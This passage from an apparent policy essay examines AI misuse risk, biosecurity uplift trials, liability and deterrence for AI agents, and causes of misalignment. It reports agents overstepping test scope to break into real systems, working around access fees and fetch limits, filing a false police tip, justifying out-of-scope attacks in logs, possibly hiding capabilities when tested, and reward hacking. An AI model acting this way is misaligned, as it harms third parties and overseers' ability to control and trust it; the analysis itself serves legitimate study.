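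The reply is weakest for hacking, where the evidence has also changed fastest. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues could cite an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but no fully autonomous attack, and they couldn't say whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks. Within months the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to attack and gave it network access. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), found that the model could combine software flaws into a complete attack. By August Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, had described AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into companies from supposedly secure internal test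 environments.

A digital attack also takes several steps, but none of them depends on a supplier of materials who could refuse an order. The main remaining obstacle is the target's own security. Digital attacks can also endanger lives without the attacker handling any dangerous material, for example when a hacker shuts down a power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people can. Although anyone could download these tools, they have mainly been used for defence, because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. This is a good precedent for large software companies but a weaker one for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect to be at real risk.

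### Defences that serve several domains

Some defences don't depend on knowing which harm will come first. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, argues that the worst risks come from combinations of factors. AI tools for biological design, for example, are most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. If he is right, fixing any one of these problems reduces the danger. Stronger cross-border policing would also help against fraud and hacking.

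Chan wants the United States and China to share information about people who try to misuse AI and to set up an emergency hotline. A terrorist group might disguise an attack on one country as the work of the other, and a hotline would let the two governments check before they retaliated. AI companies already block accounts that they link to known criminals or hostile states, which can protect against several kinds of misuse at once. Blocking accounts doesn't prevent misuse of open-weight models, because people can run them without an account.

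Cameras and recorders that digitally sign authentic footage would help people spot fakes made for fraud, blackmail or political deception. Bengio and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can remove or evade digital marks, but think a combination of methods could work better than any single one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, gives a reason to build general defences early. It warns that safeguards aren't keeping pace with AI's abilities, and that the evidence policymakers need may become clear only when it is too late to act. However, general defences require many agencies, companies and local governments to work together. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such defences, but their Knight First Amendment Institute essay admits that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent"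 at this kind of coordination.

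## The small number of people both able and willing to do great harm

Dangerous technologies have mostly done less harm than they could have, partly because very few people try to use them for mass killing. Miners and builders across Europe used dynamite in the 1890s, and almost none of them bombed anyone. Most people who did want to kill on a large scale lacked the skill, patience or organisation. Police forces therefore faced only a few serious plots at a time, which made it easier for ordinary institutions to cope. Chan, in the Brookings collection, fears that AI could remove this protection by giving small groups of non-experts, or even individuals, the means to cause large-scale harm.

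### Why attacks are rare

In May 2010, just after a man had failed to set off a car bomb in Times Square, the security expert Bruce Schneier gave three reasons in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* why such attacks were so uncommon. Guns were easy to buy in the United States and crowds were easy to find, so he thought someone willing to die could plan an effective attack in a few days. But the attack itself is the easiest part, and it is hard to bring together people, a plan and materials without making a mistake. There were also far fewer terrorists than politicians had implied, and small, random attacks didn't serve the aims of the Islamist groups that Americans feared most. He thought even the attacks of 11 September 2001 only just succeeded, although the plotters prepared them before the country was on its guard. After the Boston Marathon bombing, in remarks reprinted in The Dish's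 *Terrorism Is Rare* (2013), he also credited the FBI with breaking up terrorist networks and cutting off their money.

Difficulty alone can't explain why attacks are rare. After the London Bridge attack, the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins (2017), in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?*, pointed out that driving into pedestrians takes hardly any preparation and that vehicles and knives are everywhere. Such an attack needs only someone cold-blooded enough to carry it out, and those people are evidently scarce. In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman also found willing recruits scarce, estimating that Islamist terrorist groups had recruited fewer than 1 in 100,000 Muslims in the decade after 2001, despite their appeals.

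Online criminals also do less harm than they could. Thousands of computers that control industrial equipment have been connected to the public internet for years without security updates, yet criminals have shown little skill or interest in attacking them. Thieves want income, and an attack may cost more than it earns. That would not hold back someone who wanted destruction for its own sake.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to do great harm and still largely failed. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. It tried several times to spread biological agents but is not known to have harmed anyone that way. It then released a nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed just over twenty people and injured thousands, a terrible toll but far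 below what the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, had hoped for.

Aum's scientists had little experience of the particular work they were trying to do, and Asahara gave the important jobs to people he trusted, who weren't always the best qualified. Secrecy also stopped them from asking outsiders what they were doing wrong. Even a rich and determined group found mass killing very hard, which is somewhat reassuring. But Aum's scientists lacked, among other things, a patient expert who would answer their questions without reporting them to the police, and an AI model without safeguards might come close to being one.

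### The expected number of dangerous people

A simple multiplication makes the argument precise. Let N be the number of people in the world, w the share who are willing to kill on a large scale, and a the share who are able to. Assume for now that willingness and ability are independent, meaning that willing people are no more and no less likely than anyone else to be able. The expected number of people who are both is then:

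N × w × a

The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 1 in 10 million of the world's 8 billion people is willing to do great harm, which makes 800 people. If 1 person in 100,000 is able to do it, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.008, so there is less than a 1 per cent chance that even one such person exists. If AI raises the able share to 1 in 100 and the number of willing people stays the same, the expected number becomes 8, and the chance that no such person exists falls to about 1 in 3,000.

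The table shows how the result changes with the willing share.

| Share willing | Able: 1 in 100,000 | Able: 1 in 1,000 | Able: 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (8,000 people) | 0.08 | 8 | 80 |
| 1 in 10 million (800 people) | 0.008 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1 in 1 billion (8 people) | 0.00008 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

In every row, the danger is a thousand times greater in the last column than in the first. Whether the final number is frightening depends on w. If only eight people in the world are willing, even a thousandfold rise in ability leaves it unlikely that any of them can act.

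Nearly every adult is able to carry out a vehicle attack, so the number of attacks gives a rough idea of how few people are willing to. But it is a poor guide to how many would start an epidemic. Most terrorists have a cause and supporters, and a disease could kill those supporters too. On the other hand, someone who wants a catastrophe may see no point in killing five strangers, and so may never appear in the record of small attacks.

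Willingness also depends partly on effort. Someone with a grudge may be unwilling to spend three years on a plot that will probably fail, but willing to spend a weekend on it. If AI makes the work easier, willingness (w) may rise along with ability (a), and the model would understate the change.

### When willingness and ability go together

The assumption that willingness and ability are independent is convenient but probably false. Without it, the expected number becomes N × w × b, where b replaces a and is the share of willing people who are able. b may be smaller than a, because scientific skill usually takes years of steady work, and those years tend to give a person colleagues, an income and something to lose. It may also be larger, because people who want to kill can set out to learn how, and a group can recruit people who already know, as Aum did.

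Because ability and willingness are both so rare, even a very weak link between them would greatly increase the number of people who have both. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two traits go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always coincide. In the illustrative example, a correlation of 0.001 would mean that 1 in 100 willing people is able, instead of 1 in 100,000. The expected number of people who are both would rise from 0.008 to about 8 with no help from AI. An ordinary survey would never detect a correlation that small. The best evidence against it is the historical record, since we would probably know by now if several people had been able and willing to kill on a vast scale.

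The opposite case, in which skilled people used to be ten times less likely than others to be willing to do great harm, is more worrying for AI than it looks. In that case b was 1 in a million, and the expected number before AI was 0.0008, even lower than in the first example. That protection came from the long training, with its supervisors and career prospects. People who get their ability from an AI model skip that training. If b then rises to 1 in 100, the expected number is 8 again, but the increase is ten-thousandfold.

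So the gain among people who are willing to do great harm is a better measure than the average gain across the population, and it depends on what those people could already do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. This group is large. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*). Thirty years at that rate would produce nearly 4 million graduates, and if 1 in 10 million people is willing, the expected number of willing graduates in the United States is about 0.4.

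### What the trials of novices found

Researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps novices in biology, the field where many experts most fear mass casualties. The early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams planned attacks on paper, and those with AI did not do significantly better than those with only the web. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, meaning ability beyond what people would have with other available means. The results of another pilot, with five people in each group, favoured AI, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

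Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran by far the largest trial in a physical laboratory. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that represented parts of the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the day, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

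Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They also got further into most of the procedures. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success somewhat less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and the AI group's confidence in its assistants fell over the weeks of the study.

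These results are less conclusive than they look, because so few people finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about a third of the time. It could still rule out a very large effect, which the most alarming versions of the argument depend on.

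*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed the trial for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It examined one task that began with a step done entirely on a computer, choosing materials and a method. The original data suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far had chosen correctly but only 12 of them succeeded, so poor hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had made a choice that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from about 21 per cent to as high as 41. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and the paper found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41 per cent may overstate the novices' practical skill, since people who plan well may also be better with their hands. Even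 so, the trial is weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026 than its date suggests.

AI helped novices much more when the whole job was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 people without a science background and 47 with one on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted, the novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. About nine in ten reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. In an earlier Anthropic trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, which contributed to the company's decision to put the model under stricter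 protections.

None of these multiples comes near the thousandfold rise in the illustration. If the able share were 1.4 times as large, the expected number of dangerous people would rise from 0.008 to 0.011. If it were 4.16 times as large, the number would rise to 0.033. But small gains can compound. If a project had five successive stages and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues saw no sign of this compounding in the number of people who finished, though with nine successes in total they could easily have missed it.

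The comparison group also matters, and it is changing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam, the company's new model, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The trial included no laboratory work, and its sample was too small for statistical significance. Comparing a new model with one people can already use is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if each release in a long series added little to the one before, the total uplift over the internet alone could keep growing without any one trial showing it.

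### How developers rate their newest models

OpenAI sorts its models into risk levels before release. Under the framework it published in 2025, a model is High in biology if it could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known biological threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or could do all the work without a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its newest models on 17 November, rates them High in biology and chemistry, and Critical only in hacking. OpenAI had already treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology.

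SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the larger model as highly capable in biology but finds mixed changes since the previous generation and no distinct jump. The outside testers found that an early version, with OpenAI's external filters turned off, rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused such requests every time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary on the system card, doubts that the models should be rated Critical for biology but isn't sure, partly because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

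A High rating can't be turned into a value for *a*. OpenAI can give that rating as a precaution when it judges that a model might meaningfully help a novice, even if it doesn't know how many novices would succeed.

### What still stands in the way

The most common reason for doubting that AI could help a novice make a weapon is what biologists call tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only by doing. Jia and colleagues think this is a weaker barrier than most people assume. They estimate that someone can learn basic techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and a whole procedure in weeks or months. They think only the judgement needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, and they argue that an attacker could do harm without it. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive in a dish,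 far more than the researchers had expected. But after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, about 94 per cent of the participants had not completed the core sequence. Jia and colleagues may also underestimate the difficulty, because they draw on some sixty years of combined laboratory experience, and people with that much practice can forget how hard the first months were.

The bigger difference between the trial and a real plot is that Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and their participants did not have to hide anything. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want to build defences at these stages. If the share of people able to do great harm is limited by who can get materials and a private laboratory, better advice will raise it only slightly until the advice covers those problems too.

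Motive may also be the scarcer factor. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. These requests are weak evidence of willingness to do harm, since students, journalists and safety testers also make them. The article also reports that many scientists think present safeguards are enough. In the model, halving the willing share (w) helps exactly as much as halving the able share (a), so scarce motive is real protection. However, governments have little control over motive and no good way to measure it, and if AI raised ability far enough, even a tiny willing share would no longer be reassuring.

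AI can also help investigators by searching records and connecting tips that officers have no time to read. Aum left many traces, including chemical residues that Japanese police found near the sect's compound months before the Tokyo attack, but police had not raided the compound by the time of the attack. Questions to a company's model also leave a record, which is how Anthropic knew about the ones on pathogens, but questions to an open-weight model run at home do not. A plotter who needs no teacher or accomplices also leaves fewer people who could inform the police.

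### Agents that do the skilled work

In all of these trials a person did the work and AI gave advice, so the person's limits held back the result. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents directly on computer-based tasks that need both biology and programming, and the leading agents match or beat human experts. When an agent does the skilled work, *a* becomes roughly the share of people who can get hold of a capable agent and make it cooperate, rather than the share who have a skill or could learn it.

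AI has largely removed the skill barrier to hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The number of people able to mount a serious cyberattack then depends mostly on the developer's safeguards and on how soon an open-weight model matches its abilities.

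In biology, a person still has to handle the materials, though developers are watching for this to change. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, with harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. Physical automated laboratories mostly belong to companies and universities, which can check who is using them and for what. While that remains true, AI mainly offers a would-be biological attacker advice, and the modest results of the laboratory trial are more relevant than the agents' scores on computer-based tasks.

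Agents could also replace accomplices, which may matter as much as replacing skill. Schneier argued that conspiracies are hard to hold together, since each new member might talk, blunder or have second thoughts. Suppose, for illustration, that every member has a 1 in 10 chance of giving the plot away. A group of ten would then keep it secret about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a person acting alone. Aum needed dozens of people because no one person could do all the jobs. An open-weight agent stripped of its safeguards would neither refuse a job nor report it. The threat of prison could still deter the person giving the orders, though.

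## Deterrence when no person carries out the act

A criminal who orders an AI agent to do harm still has a reason to fear prison. When an agent does harm that nobody ordered, it is less clear who has a reason to fear punishment. This matters because governments have used the threat of punishment to control almost every dangerous technology that spread.

### How threats prevent harm

Deterrence by punishment works by threatening a penalty, and deterrence by denial works by making an act unlikely to succeed. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction around 1960, when American strategists were debating whether to threaten Soviet cities or build forces that could stop an invasion of Western Europe.

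The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version of his theory, someone commits an offence when:

G > p × F

Here G is the gain, p is the probability of punishment and F is the penalty, in the same units as the gain. Suppose a fraudster can take $500 from each victim, runs a 1 in 100 risk of punishment each time, and would find the penalty as bad as losing $200,000. His expected penalty is $2,000, so the fraud isn't worth it. If the risk falls to 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is only $200 and the fraud pays. Denial works by reducing the gain. If banks block nine attempts in ten, he makes an average of $50 per attempt, which is less than the expected penalty even at the lower risk.

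In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment. In theory, doubling the punishment F deters as well as doubling the probability p of being caught, but real offenders don't behave that way. Putting more police where crimes happen reduces crime, while adding years to already long sentences does little.

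The threat of a penalty works best when the authorities are likely to find the offender, and it always needs someone who would suffer the penalty. An AI agent has no money or liberty to lose, so the penalty has to fall on a person or company that made, supplied or used it.

### Four ways an agent can do harm

Who that should be depends on how the harm came about.

| What happened | Whom a penalty can still deter | Evidence needed |
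|---|---|---|
| A person orders the harm | That person | The order, and a record linking the person to the agent |
| A person gives a lawful instruction and the agent breaks the law | The developer, and the user if the user was careless | The instruction, the agent's log, and what the developer knew about such behaviour |
| A person deploys an agent recklessly | The deployer | What the deployer knew about the danger, and which precautions it skipped |
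| Nobody now directs the system | Whoever launched it, and anyone who knowingly keeps it running | Who started it, whose computers it runs on, and whether their owners had been warned |

Someone who orders an agent to commit fraud is as guilty as someone who writes the emails himself, but he is difficult to find. With an agent on a rented server, he needs no accomplice who might talk, which could cut the risk in the example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In theory, a government could restore deterrence by making the penalty two and a half times as heavy, but Nagin's findings suggest that this would achieve little. Keeping records that let police trace agents is more promising, though someone who runs an open-weight model at home can delete the records.

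A person who gives an AI a lawful instruction usually lacks the intent or knowledge that criminal law requires. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a case. The AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the hacking safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

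Nobody at the institute wanted this. Punishing the testers could at most have persuaded them to turn off internet access, which they have since stopped enabling by default. Penalizing the developer would do more good, because the developer has more influence over how often a model oversteps.

An agent's own log can look strangely like a confession. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one of the OpenAI agents that took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, its peers were doing it and they should continue. From a human employee, that would be strong evidence of guilt. From an agent it is evidence only of what happened, and it proves nothing about the intentions of whoever set the task. (Why a system might act against its instructions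 is the subject of the next section.)

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that deploy agents decide how much autonomy an agent has by default and which safeguards to include. People make those choices in advance, when the prospect of a penalty can still change them. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the choice was careless, because courts, as Großmann notes, judge negligence by what was knowable at the time.

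The evidence gets harder to interpret when companies share the work. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it broke into real systems. Each company could argue that the other should have checked the connection. Courts have long dealt with accidents like this by letting the victim recover full damages from either party, leaving the two to divide the cost between them.

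An agent may also keep running after the person who launched it has died, lost interest or lost control. A penalty for the launch can discourage others from doing the same, but it won't stop this agent. Threatening the owners of the computers it runs on would be more useful. The law can punish a hosting company for knowingly leaving a harmful agent running on its servers. If the agent runs on stolen computers whose owners don't know about it, the only remaining option is denial.

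### The Morris worm, the monkey and the bus driver

Harm from something that nobody was directing at the time predates AI. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin. He seems to have wanted it to spread quietly. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but an administrator could fool that check, so Morris had the worm copy itself one time in seven even when it found one. That was far too often, and computers across the country slowed down or crashed under the load. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

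A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage. The appeal court disagreed in 1991, holding that it was enough to prove he intended to get into computers without permission.

The case shows that a court can punish someone for releasing a program they can no longer control. It is less helpful when an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative while doing a lawful job, because nobody intended the break-in. Punishment also depended on a suitable law and on finding Morris, which investigators managed partly because a friend accidentally revealed his initials to a newspaper. Prosecutors in the Philippines had to drop their case against the suspected creator of the ILOVEYOU worm of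 2000 because the country had no law against what he had done.

The keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm they did not intend. In *May v Burdett*, decided in England in 1846, a woman bitten by a monkey won damages because its owner had kept it knowing that it tended to bite. She did not have to prove that he had been careless. This rule, called strict liability, makes someone pay for harm however careful they were. Courts assume that lions and other wild species are dangerous, but the victim of a farm animal traditionally has to show that the keeper knew that particular animal was dangerous.

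Lawmakers would have to choose between these rules for AI. AI companies publish safety reports listing misbehaviour they have seen in their models, which would be good evidence that a company knew its model tended to misbehave. But if liability depends on knowledge, a company has a reason not to look for misbehaviour. Treating every capable agent as the law treats a lion, with the developer liable whatever it knew, would remove that reason, but careful developers would then have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

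The law that holds employers liable for their employees' acts best fits an AI agent that oversteps its instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across a rival bus's path anyway and damaged the bus. The company had to pay because the driver had been doing its work, however badly. A company that deploys an AI agent with good instructions could be liable in the same way.

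These precedents weaken the claim of novelty much more for compensation than for deterrence. The London driver could lose his job or be sued himself, so he already had a reason to take care, and his employer's liability added a second. Neither risk applies to an agent, so all of the deterrence has to work through the company. The company does have one advantage over the omnibus firm, because it can retrain a model and replace every copy it controls, whereas no employer can change the habits of its whole workforce overnight.

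### Two gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the idea of a responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so blaming either may be unfair.

John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when someone suffers a serious wrong, people want to see a guilty party punished. But a robot is not a suitable target for punishment, and its makers may have done nothing wicked. Danaher worried that the public would find scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

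His worry has some support. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She had been careless, but she hadn't chosen the car's software or decided to put only one person in it.

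The usual reply to Matthias is that the law can make deployers and developers pay whether or not they deserve blame. Courts and legislatures have started to do this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about refunds, and the tribunal awarded him about C$800. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, count software as a product, so its makers can owe compensation for some kinds of harm without proof of carelessness.

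This reply works for deterrence, because the prospect of a large bill can make a company test its agents more thoroughly whether or not the company is wicked. The reply doesn't answer Danaher, since an insurer's payment rarely satisfies people who want someone punished. But that unsatisfied desire doesn't by itself make harm more common.

A more serious limit is that a defendant can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds that amount (Steven Shavell, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986). Suppose a company worth $10 billion could spend $50 million a year to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Society's expected loss would fall by $900 million a year. The company's expected loss would fall by only $9 million, because it can't lose more than $10 billion, so liability alone gives it no financial reason to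 spend the money.

Shavell's point also applies to individuals, at much smaller sums. Few people who run an open-weight agent at home could pay even $1 million in damages. Lawmakers could require insurance, as many countries do for drivers, or a minimum level of assets, as many do for nuclear operators. They could also set safety rules that inspectors enforce before anything goes wrong, which matters most for catastrophic losses that no insurer could cover.

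### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes an incident from that summer in which these difficulties combined. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

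Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached the page for a real murder on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings, and filled in the form. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty.

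Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. A person who sent that tip would have broken the law, but no one at Anthropic knew about it, so nobody had the knowledge that the offence requires. The incident is mainly a case of an agent overstepping a lawful instruction. The instruction was also somewhat careless, since telling a model to make up tasks on random live websites makes something like this fairly likely.

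The police would have had great difficulty tracing the tip themselves. They didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam; it had never reached an investigator.

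Denial therefore worked, while punishment had no target. The police's existing spam filter stopped the tip before it wasted any detective's time, although a more convincing tip might have got through. In Becker's terms, p depended almost entirely on whether Anthropic searched its own records and told the truth about them. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs was affected.

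Even a company that wants to find such incidents can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three break-ins to real systems. A fourth, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

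In all four break-ins the models stuck to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide evidence. If a model did hide evidence, searches like this would be much less reliable. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The Philadelphia tip was far less serious, but it happened during an ordinary task on the web.

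Anthropic is changing its training to make this behaviour rarer. It has also switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch it. The threat of liability is supposed to produce this kind of response, though here publicity may have been enough. A less conscientious company might keep fewer records if it were fined for every incident it admitted, so the penalty for concealing an incident would have to be much heavier than the penalty for the incident itself.

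### Current proposals

Some proposals would make agents easier to trace. Alan Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that the people and websites dealing with it can check, with attached information such as its past incidents. If the Philadelphia site had required one, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July. But tip lines allow anonymous messages because witnesses may be afraid, so the site would have needed a way to tell an unidentified agent from a frightened person. Criminals would also leave the identifier off. The scheme would work best where a service can refuse unidentified agents without turning away people, as a bank could with automated payments. There it would also serve as deterrence by denial.

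In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to commit crimes for their users whenever they can get away with it. Such agents would lack the fear of prison that might make a human henchman refuse. The paper also proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents without treating them as legal persons, and require agents acting for the government to be law-following.

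Their proposal would help most when a person orders the harm. It also gives developers a target written down in advance, which Großmann finds missing from broader ideas of AI that follows "human values". However, he argues that nobody can guarantee a complex system will meet even a clear target in every situation. The Philadelphia tip supports him, because the model did something unlawful without anyone asking it to. A developer could come closer to a guarantee by limiting an agent to a list of approved actions. This would probably have prevented the tip, but it would make the agent less useful.

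Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems themselves have something to lose and can be deterred. The idea works only for a system that has lasting goals and cares about keeping what it owns, and nothing in the Philadelphia incident suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 is such a system.

In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In Becker's terms, the combination makes sense because evaluators would make it harder for a company to overlook or hide an incident, and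 liability would make the company pay for it.

Compensation alone would have cost Anthropic almost nothing in Philadelphia because the spam filter had prevented nearly all of the harm. If lawmakers want to discourage near misses, they need fines that don't depend on the damage done. An American law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, whose open-weight model might be running on anyone's computer.

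## Systems that pursue goals their users did not choose

Fines and damages give a developer a reason to correct its models, but the developer still has to find out what to correct. How hard that is depends on why the model did harm.

### Three kinds of failure

A malfunctioning system fails to do what its designers built it to do. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for its allotted space. Investigators found the fault within weeks, and engineers corrected it.

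When people specify a goal badly, the system works properly but pursues the wrong thing. YouTube used to promote videos largely by their number of views, which rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 it began to favour watch time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should make sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" (quoted in Großmann).

This mistake is easier to make with AI, because developers don't write most of a model's goals down. They reward outputs that score well in training, and the model may learn something they didn't intend. Sometimes it finds a way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets without finishing the race. In other cases the model learns a goal that matched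 the intended one only during training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained a program to reach a coin at the end of each level of a video game. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program ran past it to the end of the level.

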